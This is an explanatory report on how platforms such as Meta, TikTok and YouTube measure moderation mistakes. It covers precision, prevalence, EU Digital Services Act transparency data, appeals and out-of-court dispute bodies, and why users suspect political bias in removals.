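Prevalence, which Meta estimates from a sample of views, measures what enforcement missed. The sample has to be large because violations are rare. Meta put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain seven or eight violating ones on average, but could easily contain four or twelve by chance. A platform would have to label more than a million views in a simple random sample to get a range as narrow as 0.07–0.08%. It can label fewer if it samples extra views of posts with high classifier scores and gives each of those views less weight in the total.

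The labels also have to be nearly perfect. If reviewers mislabel one harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, they add 0.1 percentage points to the measured prevalence, which is more than the prevalence of nudity on Facebook.

Estimating precision takes a much smaller sample because Meta draws the sample from removals, most of which are correct. About 3,100 labelled removals are enough to estimate a precision of 91% to within one percentage point. Meta gives its estimates as ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

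Labelling mistakes tend to make precision look worse than it is. Suppose the true precision is 91% and each labeller gets one decision in 20 wrong. With one labeller per removal, the measured precision would be about 87%, because labellers would mark some correct removals as mistakes. This is why Meta sometimes uses a second labeller and a tiebreaker. If the three make their mistakes independently, together they get about one item in 140 wrong, and the measured precision rises to just over 90%.

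In practice, the three labellers' mistakes are not independent, because they follow the same instructions. If those instructions wrongly treat a reclaimed slur as an attack, all three will confirm the removal. Precision therefore measures how often removals match Meta's rules as its own labellers understand them, so a removal can count as correct even if the rule is bad.

Meta's figure covers most enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, but not all, and the samples come from "multiple languages". The company says it is working to add more actions and languages. If a language is missing from the samples, mistakes in that language don't affect the figure.

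### From a percentage to a count

Meta estimates how many posts it removed by mistake, which precision alone does not show, and calls this number false positive volume. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company measures precision for each kind of harm, uses it to estimate the number of mistakes in that category, and adds up the results.

The example quarter below is invented, but its scale is realistic. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter and on fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement.

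| Rule | Removals | Precision | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 million | 97% | 9.0 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 70% | 2.4 million |
| Bullying | 4 million | 60% | 1.6 million |
| Total | 312 million | 95.8% | 13.0 million |

The overall precision of 95.8% comes almost entirely from the spam removals. Staff who applied that figure to the removals for violence would expect about 330,000 mistakes instead of 2.4 million.

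Multiplying total removals by a sample's overall error rate works only if the sample has the same mix of removals as the period being measured, and it often won't. To get a reliable figure for each of the three rules, a team might check 1,000 removals under each. It would find 2,270 correct decisions out of 3,000, or 75.7%, which is an error rate of 24.3%. Applying that rate to all 312 million removals would give 76 million mistakes, nearly six times the true number.

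The mix also changes over time. Suppose a wave of spam ends, and the platform makes only 100 million spam removals in the next quarter. If nothing else changes, it makes 7 million mistakes in 112 million removals. Using last quarter's precision of 95.8% would give an estimate of only 4.7 million mistakes. Overall precision falls to 93.8%, even though the software is as accurate as before on every rule and makes six million fewer mistakes.

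Meta's method is weak when it has too few samples to measure a category, because it then uses the precision of the next broader category. If the broader category consists mostly of easy cases, the estimated error rate will be too low for difficult ones.

### One in ten, or less than one in a thousand

Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in its report for the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives the same numbers as totals for the quarter. Together they come to 52.7 million, or about 573,000 wrongful removals a day.

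These counts help to reconcile Meta's two percentages. If precision were exactly 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, the lowest values consistent with Meta's report, 36.5 million mistakes would mean 365 million removals on Facebook, and 16.2 million mistakes would mean about 125 million on Instagram.

| Third quarter of 2025, Facebook and Instagram | Amount | Wrongful removals as a share |
|---|---|---|
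| Content wrongly removed | 52.7 million | |
| Content removed (inferred) | about 490 million or more | about 11% or less |
| All content | at least 200 billion | about 0.03% or less |

The chance that a removal by Meta was a mistake is about one in ten, while the chance that Meta wrongly removed any given piece of content is less than 0.1%. The second figure covers all content, including billions of ordinary comments that no rule applies to. A platform can lower it without making better decisions, by attracting more posts or removing fewer. Neither figure includes the violations that Meta failed to remove.

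By mid-2026, Instagram's precision had risen to about 92%. If it removed as much content as in the earlier quarter, its wrongful removals would have fallen from 16.2 million to about 10 million.

Short failures can be hard to see in quarterly figures. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If that period lasted three days, a doubling from the earlier rate would have added about 1.7 million wrongful removals but raised the quarter's total by only 3%.

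The count also barely reflects how much harm each mistake does. Meta defines false positive volume as a number of content items, so a wrongly suspended account does not add to it unless posts are also removed. In autumn 2026, Meta's platforms restricted pages belonging to the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula, and to a Senate candidate in Florida, and Wallace reported that the company blamed errors in its systems both times. Losing a page shortly before an election harms a candidate far more than losing a comment harms its author.

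### What restorations leave out

TikTok publishes the number of videos it reinstates after further review. In the first quarter of 2026, it restored 8,838,710 of the 184 million videos it had removed worldwide, or 4.8%, according to IT-Online. The share was slightly lower in the third quarter of 2025, based on figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*.

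| TikTok, worldwide | Third quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 204.5 million | 184.0 million |
| Removed by automation | 186.6 million (91.2%) | 178.0 million (96.7%) |
| Videos restored | 8.95 million (4.4%) | 8.84 million (4.8%) |

The share of removed videos that were later restored rose as automation increased, so the additional automated removals may have included more mistakes. But the share would also rise if more users complained or if TikTok rechecked more videos.

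Restorations understate mistakes because a video comes back only if someone notices the mistake and whoever checks the case agrees. Many users don't notice, don't care enough to appeal or assume that it would be pointless. The second check can also repeat the first mistake. Some removals can't be appealed, such as those where Meta has extreme safety concerns. If TikTok's worldwide precision were 91%, like Facebook's, it would have wrongly removed about 16.6 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and restored just over half of them.

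Platforms restore a small amount of content for reasons other than a mistake, as Meta does when circumstances change. The number of restorations is therefore an imperfect minimum for the number of mistakes, but these exceptions are unlikely to outnumber the mistakes that nobody reported.

TikTok claims much higher accuracy for its automated moderation in the EU than its restoration figures suggest. In the second half of 2025 it removed about 112 million pieces of content there, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, Social Media Today reported. TikTok said 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If so, about 2.5 million decisions were not, or nearly 14,000 a day.

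An error rate of 2.4% in the EU is hard to reconcile with a restoration rate of 4.8% worldwide, since restorations should be fewer than mistakes. Mistakes by human reviewers probably don't explain the gap. At an error rate of 2.4%, software would have wrongly removed about 4.3 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Even if TikTok restored all of them, it would also have had to restore three quarters of the six million videos it removed by other routes to reach the 4.8% rate. More likely, the software makes more mistakes outside the EU, or TikTok's test of a correct decision misses some of the mistakes that users later get reversed.

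### When the measurement changes

Prevalence can change even if users see the same posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an increase in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to training that helped reviewers label violations more accurately. Meta gave a similar explanation for several increases in the second half of 2025.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 0.10% of views go to violent content. Reviewers recognise 70% of it and wrongly label one harmless view in 10,000 as violent, so they measure a prevalence of 0.08%. After training, they recognise 90% and mislabel harmless views at the same rate. The measured prevalence rises by a quarter to 0.10%, which happens to be the true figure.

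Outsiders cannot distinguish an increase caused by a change in how reviewers label content from a real one. Social Media Today said Meta's explanation made it hard to tell whether the increases in the third quarter of 2025 were significant. Meta could check by asking newly trained reviewers to relabel an old sample. If the figure for that sample also rises, the labeling has changed. Precision also depends on reviewers' labels, so it is open to the same doubt.

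In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next figures, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited large language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may fully explain the fall, but the method of measurement was changing over the same period, which makes the two figures harder to compare.

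If a platform uses similar models for enforcement and measurement, the measurement can also miss the violations that enforcement missed. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views go to violating posts, and the platform removes the posts behind 60 of those views because its model detects them. The other 40 views go to posts that the model wrongly classifies as harmless. A careful human reviewer would measure a prevalence of 0.04%, but the same model would measure close to zero. To catch this error, the platform needs people to label a random part of the sample without seeing the model's labels.

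### What platforms report to the EU

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. Their early reports were hard to compare because each company used its own formats and categories. The first reports in a common, machine-readable format appeared in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The categories now match those in the EU's database of statements of reasons, so outsiders can check one against the other.

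*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines transparency reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. The reports include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave a post up.

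The last column of the table is calculated from the other three figures and does not appear in the reports. The calculation assumes that all three figures describe the same set of decisions.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of checked items that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
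| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

X's figures imply that about 75 of every 100 items its software assessed were violations. For every 100 violations, the software missed about 1.35 and wrongly acted on about 0.20 harmless items, a total of 1.55 wrong decisions. Its accuracy rate means it made 1.16 wrong decisions for every 100 items, and 1.16 divided by 1.55 is about 0.75.

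If software removed everything in a set where 75% of the items were violations, its precision would be 75%, meaning that 75% of its removals were correct. On a live platform, where violations are rare, the same approach would have a precision closer to 1%. The figures for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content are compatible with a violation rate that low, but those for Pinterest, TikTok and X are not. X's 99.8% precision is therefore no evidence that its software is better than Facebook's, which has 96%.

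Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same decisions, because together they would mean that more than 100% of items were violations. Snapchat reported its results by country, so the overall figures may be averages that are inconsistent with each other. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is also suspicious, because it is identical to the share of violating content that TikTok said its software had acted on without human review. That share excludes violations that nobody found, so if TikTok entered it as recall, the figure doesn't measure how much the software misses.

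Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures because almost all posts are harmless, and leaving them up counts as correct. If 0.3% of posts break a rule, software that removes nothing is 99.7% accurate. Facebook could report an accuracy that rounded to 100% even though its software missed nearly half of the violations.

Facebook's recall estimate of 52% may be more accurate than X's 98.7%, because estimated recall depends on how hard a company looks for the violations its software missed. YouTube's recall was 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that it tested the two on very different material or defined recall differently.

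Facebook's precision in this table is also higher than the roughly 90% that Meta reports for the platform worldwide. Both figures can be right, because the EU figure covers automated systems, while the worldwide figure also includes removals by human reviewers.

The EU also requires these figures for each of its 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24, and X supplied seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. The results therefore can't show whether TikTok's software works as well in Estonian as in German. Even Meta's figures leave out Arabic and other languages that aren't official in the EU.

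### The database of individual decisions

The eight platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons for the second half of 2025, one for each restriction. These should add up to the totals in the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
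|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The two sets of figures nearly match for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, but YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Some companies may count actions differently in the two places. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that the two sets come from partly separate workflows within each company.

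X is the most extreme case. It filed about 220,000 statements, roughly 1% of the actions in its own report. All of them concerned illegal content, and nearly all described it as synthetic media. X marked practically all of these decisions as made without automation, yet it made them the same day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that X moderates by hand. X's report, by contrast, was among the most detailed and complete of the eight.

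Other platforms' entries on automation are also unreliable:

- Facebook and Instagram did not mark a single decision as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation.
- Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, following detection by people, but its report gives a very high share of fully automated ones.
- TikTok marked 91% as fully automated, which roughly agrees with its report.

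The share of automated decisions in the database ranges from almost nothing to 91%, and much of the difference comes from how companies fill in the form, because its categories are open to interpretation. If a reviewer adds an image to a hash bank and software then removes 10,000 copies, one company might call those removals fully automated, while another might call them partly automated because a person judged the original. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission for clearer definitions and for automatic checks that reject faulty reports before publication.

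The law requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay", but TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year and had a median delay of 17.6 days. X's median delay was 30.9 days. An apparent sudden change in enforcement during those months might therefore be only a gap in the filings.

These weaknesses limit what the database can show about major events. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, the months around the European Parliament elections, in *When Transparency Falls Short*. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described the most extensive election measures in their risk reports. But the database showed no meaningful change around the vote in the number of moderation actions or the time they took. The platforms may have done little that was new, or the database may be too coarse to show what they did. The study also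 compared the database's first 100 days with the last 100 days of this period and found that the early concerns about its reliability persisted.

Estimates of long-term trends in enforcement are also uncertain. TikTok filed about 2.6 million EU statements a day in those eight months of 2024 but 0.9 million a day in the second half of 2025, a drop of 65%. TikTok's report gives 1.4 million a day for the later period, which would make the drop 47%.

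Even if every entry were complete and on time, the database would not show how often the platforms are wrong. A statement of reasons gives the category, grounds and date of a decision, but it does not include or identify the post. Researchers can check whether a company's numbers agree, but not whether a particular removal was correct. To estimate how often removals are wrong, they would need a random sample of the removed posts.

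## How do mistakes multiply, and how are they put right?

Wrongful removals tend to come in batches because software repeats a mistake on every post that meets the same condition. Users appeal one at a time, so a successful appeal may restore a single post while the software keeps wrongly removing others.

### A wrong entry in a fingerprint bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook's software removed the comment, which had three views and no user reports, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

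The cartoon broke no rule, but it had been added by mistake to a bank of image fingerprints for criminal organisations, so the software was deleting copies of it across the platform. Meta told the board that two reviewers normally have to agree before an image enters such a bank. Either that safeguard failed or two people made the same mistake.

Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won. The user whose case reached the board was among the five who lost. Meta upheld that removal under a different rule, against threats of violence, and later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

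The cartoon stayed in the bank even after 210 successful appeals. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had acted on it when the board took up the case a month later. Meta did not restore the remaining copies or cancel the strikes that came with the removals until then.

Meta barred the board from publishing the number of removals. On YouTube in spring 2020, users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. At that rate, 215 appeals would mean more than 7,000 removals. But a cartoon about police violence may have prompted a larger share of users to appeal, which would make the number lower.

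Meta described its remedies in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023). The most direct is a "circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a few successful appeals so that staff can recheck it. This might have ended the cartoon's removals after the first few appeals. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless images, which prevent later removals of the same pictures.

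The company refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would be misleading because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. In this case, appeals corrected the decisions on 210 posts but did not fix what had caused the mistakes.

### A bug in the software

A bug can cause wrongful removals without anyone misjudging a post. In late 2025, one briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. Meta announced the increase but did not give dates, name the faulty system or say whether it had restored the posts.

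A bug can be harder to spot through appeals than a bad entry in a matching bank. If it affects unrelated posts, each appeal seems to concern an ordinary mistake, and staff can see the problem only in the total. Once they find the bug, they can use the decision logs to look up everything the faulty version removed and restore it in bulk, including posts from users who never appealed.

### Losing the human check

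YouTube's software normally sends suspicious videos to reviewers, who clear millions each quarter because they break no rule. In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of those reviewers from working. YouTube chose to let software remove more videos by itself rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, as it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

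The table combines YouTube's figures with counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

| | First quarter 2020 | Second quarter 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
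| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

Removals reached a record, but they were only 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, so the jump from the first quarter exaggerates the change. The success rate of appeals is better evidence that accuracy fell, because users appealed roughly the same share of removals as before but were twice as likely to win.

To stop these mistakes from spreading, YouTube also gave no strike when software removed a video without human review, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. A wrongly removed video therefore usually did not bring its owner closer to losing the channel.

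### Strikes and linked accounts

Where mistaken removals do lead to strikes, people who post a lot run the greatest risk. Suppose a platform bans any account that collects five strikes in a year, and its software wrongly removes 1% of the prop maker's videos. If he posts 20 videos a year, the chance that mistakes alone get him banned is less than one in 700,000. If he posts 300, it is about 18%, or about 72% if the error rate is 2%. His real risk could be higher, because software that wrongly removes one video of a replica pistol is likely to remove similar ones.

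Meta's strikes expire after a year, and the company disables accounts that accumulate a set number of them, with a separate limit for severe violations. It can also disable an account after a single violation if the harm is serious enough, such as child sexual exploitation. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) found that Instagram's only intermediate penalty is a temporary ban on livestreaming, a feature open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Meta's public explanations also contradicted each other, with one page giving five strikes as the trigger for a 30-day restriction and another giving ten.

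In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for supposed child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Instagram banned one of them, a former teacher from London whom the BBC called Ryan, in May. In June a human moderator checked the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and restored his account. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, he lost the Instagram account again and, for the first time, his Facebook account. The Facebook account came back two days later.

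Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them, which suggests that its ordinary appeals process had missed those mistakes. When the Oversight Board invited comments on account bans, it received more than 750 usable ones, mostly from users who did not understand their ban or thought it was wrong. Some had opened a new account and lost that as well, because Meta forbids banned users to return. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so these complaints can't show how common wrongful bans are.

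YouTube's penalties also extend from one channel to others. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes all the channel's videos. The owner may not use or create any other channel, and the ban covers channels in which the owner is "repeatedly or prominently featured", according to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*. One wrong termination, or one wrong guess about who owns a channel, can therefore take down several channels.

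That seems to be what happened to Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers. In November 2025, YouTube terminated his channel because of a supposed link to channels it had removed over copyright, then rejected his appeal, according to Sportskeeda's *YouTube falsely terminating creators' channels controversy*. His channel was back on 4 November, a day after he made the case public. Other creators reported similar terminations.

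YouTube then reviewed hundreds of complaints from social media, concluded that most of its decisions had been correct and found no widespread bug, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses wave of sudden channel bans*. It also told creators that it reverses only a small percentage of its enforcement actions, Search Engine Journal reported. Even a small percentage can affect many people, because YouTube terminated over 12 million channels in 2025, according to *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* (Stewart, 2025). If one in 1,000 of those terminations was wrong, over 12,000 channels were affected.

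### Where a person enters an appeal

Suppose the prop maker lives in the EU and a platform has removed his video. His appeal might go like this:

1. The platform sends him a statement of reasons with a way to appeal. EU law gives him at least six months to complain, free of charge.
2. Software sorts the complaint. It may restore the video at once, for example if the rule has changed since the removal.
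3. A reviewer watches the video and applies the rule again. This is normally the first time a person sees it.
4. If the reviewer finds that the pistol is a replica, the video returns and the platform cancels the strike.
5. If he loses, he can go to an outside dispute body or a court. On Meta's platforms he can also try the Oversight Board, which chooses the cases it hears.

Users often doubt that the third step takes place. YouTube says that a person reviews every appeal against a content decision. But in November 2025, creators who had lost whole channels reported rejections within minutes, according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*. A reviewer can settle an obvious case quickly, so a fast rejection does not prove that software made it, but a decision to end a channel with years of videos should usually take longer. At Meta, software has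 rejected some appeals by itself, including the one over the video from Al-Shifa Hospital.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The rule covers only the complaint, so a platform may still automate the original removal. It also does not state how much the staff must do. A platform could have a person decide every complaint, or have staff approve a model's proposed decisions in bulk. Bulk approval could satisfy the wording while correcting far fewer mistakes.

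Having people decide complaints would take far fewer staff than having them check every upload. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems by February 2026, and that about 30% were reversed. If those complaints arrived over two years and each took two minutes, about 2,100 full-time reviewers could have handled them all, which is fewer than TikTok's EU moderation team alone. Platforms would need more in practice, because the complaints come in many languages and some take much longer than two minutes.

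### The case against Meta's complaint process

An appeal is also more useful if the user can add information that the first decision left out. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act by not letting users challenge decisions effectively, because users could not explain why they disagreed or send evidence. Under such a process, the prop maker could not have pointed out that the pistol was a replica, and the second check would have had the same information as the first. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its appeals process, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

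The Commission settled this part of the case on 30 November 2026 by making Meta's commitments legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times reported in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) that Meta will add a text box to the appeal form and let users attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Other parts of the investigation into Meta continue.

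The changes should help a reviewer or a model reach a better decision. None of the commitments The Brussels Times lists concerns the role people play in deciding complaints.

### Taking the dispute outside

The Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. The service is free for users, and platforms pay a fee for each case. Platforms could object that the fee gives the centre a reason to attract disputes, although they owe it whoever wins.

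The centre first checks whether it can handle a dispute, then asks the platform for the content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Otherwise its staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules. The average case took 65 days. Platforms have to engage in good faith but do not have to follow the decision.

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). It made 10,285 decisions:

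- 7,378 default decisions, because the platform did not supply the content;
- 1,714 decisions against the platform after a review;
- 1,193 decisions for the platform after a review.

Users won 88% of these decisions, but most of those wins were defaults, which do not tell anyone whether the platform was wrong. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The result varied with the type of dispute:

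| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after review | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Platforms almost never supplied the evidence in suspension cases. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes answered that they could not find the content, even though the user had given the details the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. In other cases they sent only the user's profile text, which was of little use. The centre can often use a link to view a post that is still online, but it can't see a suspended account without the platform's help. Platforms therefore decide which suspension cases the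 centre can examine, so the 35% may come from cases that were easier for them to defend.

A default decision seldom satisfies users, because they win the ruling but often still don't have their account. The centre hears from people frustrated by this every week. Courthouse News reported that the centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, saw recurring failures across thousands of disputes but did not go as far as accusing the platforms of systematically breaking the law.

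Platforms do not always carry out the centre's decisions, even after a full review. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Some individual users did better. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

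### Why overturn rates are not error rates

Overturn rates of 30%, 52% or 59% describe only the cases that people chose to dispute. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 of the 100 wronged users appeal, along with 30 of the other 900, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, half the appeals succeed, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. If the platform then makes the appeal form so tedious that only 20 of the wronged users and five of the others complete it, the overturn rate rises to 80%, although the platform is no more accurate.

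YouTube's appeal figures for spring 2020 show little about how many of its removals were mistakes. It removed 11.4 million videos, reinstated 161,000 of them (1.4%) after appeals, and rejected a similar number of appeals. Nobody appealed the other 97% of removals. If every appeal decision was correct, the error rate could have been anywhere from 1.4%, if all the unappealed removals were right, to 98.6%, if they were all wrong. Both extremes are implausible, but appeals alone can't narrow the range.

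The choice of cases matters even more at the Appeals Centre. The three campaigning organisations, which look for hate speech that platforms have missed, brought nearly half of the disputes the Centre reviewed about content left up, and won 68% of those they brought. Platforms clearly left up many posts that broke their own rules, but the 68% figure doesn't measure what share of all reported posts platforms judged wrongly.

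The Colombian cartoon is an exception. Every removal in that batch involved the same picture, so the 210 successful appeals were strong evidence that the removals nobody had appealed were also wrong. Meta could restore those copies without waiting for more appeals.

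## Why do users think a person singled them out?

Many users whose posts disappear conclude that someone at the company disliked them or their politics. Usually nobody there had seen the post, because software makes most removals. But people write the rules and choose the thresholds that the software applies, and they do sometimes act against a particular person.

### What users believe

Most Americans think social media sites probably censor political viewpoints on purpose. In the February 2024 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Views of Tech Companies* (2024), 93% of Republicans thought it likely that the sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable, including 66% who thought it very likely. Among Democrats, 74% thought it likely, up from 66% two years earlier. In the same survey, 44% of adults said that major technology companies favour liberals over conservatives,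 nearly the same share as in 2018, while 15% said the reverse and 37% said the companies support both equally.

That survey predates Meta's 2025 decision to loosen its rules, but distrust has not gone away. In June 2026, 69% of Americans said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). Substantial shares also think these companies intentionally keep news from the public (St. Aubin, 2026, *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.*).

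Some of the anger comes from a misunderstanding of the law. The First Amendment restricts the American government, not private companies. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Free Speech Online* that fewer than half of Americans know that it does not require Facebook to let everyone speak freely. Yet 65% agreed in 2025 that free speech does not require platforms to spread everyone's views, up from 59% in 2022. Many people therefore accept that a platform may choose what to show, but suspect that its choices are political.

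In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation and studied their "folk theories", the explanations people build from their own experience of a system they can't inspect. The survey doesn't measure how common such theories are among users who haven't been moderated.

A later project, described in Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning*, combined a survey with about three dozen interviews, including some with platform staff who design moderation policies. It found that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them at some point, meaning it had secretly hidden their posts or shown them to fewer people. These users were disproportionately male, conservative, Latino or not cisgender. Conservatives and transgender people tend to suspect platforms of opposite biases, so some of them must be wrong about the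 motive, even if all of them are right that fewer people saw their posts.

### One picture, two users

Suppose Ana and Ben post the same news photograph of a police car burning at a protest. By evening, Ana's post is gone but Ben's is still up. Ana supports the protest and Ben's profile shows that he opposes it, so she concludes that the platform is silencing her side.

On this fictional platform, software removes a post if it scores above 0.80 for inciting violence. With no caption, the photograph scores 0.65. Any one of these differences could explain the result:

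| What differed | Ana's post | Ben's post |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | "Who's next?" raised the score to 0.86 | "Outside my flat just now" lowered it to 0.40 |
| Account history | A recent strike for incitement, which lowers her threshold to 0.60 | No strikes |
| User report | Someone reported it, and a reviewer took it as praise for arson | Nobody reported it |
| Views | 50,000 views triggered a second check, by a larger model that scored it 0.84 | 40 views, so no second check |
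| Timing | She posted after staff had lowered the threshold to 0.60 | He posted before the change, which did not apply to older posts |
| Test group | She was among the 5% of users on whom staff were trying a threshold of 0.60 | He was among the other 95% |

The caption and the strike come from what the two users did, while the timing and the test group have nothing to do with either user. Matching could produce the same result without any score. If staff had added the photograph to a bank of banned images, Ben's copy might have gone undetected because he had cropped it.

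A user report is different, because the person who reported Ana's post may well have picked it out for its politics. In that case, the reviewer saw her post only because somebody wanted it removed, while Ben's post never reached a reviewer.

Politics could also affect the score without anyone intending it. If posts with the protesters' slogans were labelled as violent more often in the training data than similar posts by their opponents, the model would give Ana's caption a higher score than an equally harmless one from the other side. Ana can't test this with one post, but a researcher could publish the same picture from many similar accounts, with matched slogans from both sides, and compare the removal rates.

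Coincidence also creates suspicion at this scale. Suppose 100 million people each publish 20 harmless posts a month, and software wrongly removes one harmless post in 1,000. By chance alone, nearly 19,000 people would lose at least two posts in the same month, and about 110 would lose three or more. In practice, mistakes cluster on similar posts, so the numbers would be higher. Each of these people would see a pattern in their own account but not the millions of accounts with no wrongful removals.

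### What the notice leaves out

Suppose Ana's notice reads, "Your post goes against our rules on violence and incitement." Any row of the table could lead to this notice. Ana can see the photograph, her own opinions and Ben's, but not the scores, the threshold, the report or the test group. When she looks for a difference between the two posts, politics is one of the few she can find.

A more useful notice might read: "Software removed this post because the picture and caption together looked like a call to violence. No user reported it." Ana would then know that no hostile reviewer or neighbour was behind the removal, and she would know what to dispute. Platforms do have reasons to withhold some details, since exact scores would help spammers find the threshold and naming the person who reported a post could expose them to revenge. Neither reason justifies hiding whether a person or software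 made the decision. In the EU, the statement of reasons has to cover the use of automation, although platforms fill in that part inconsistently.

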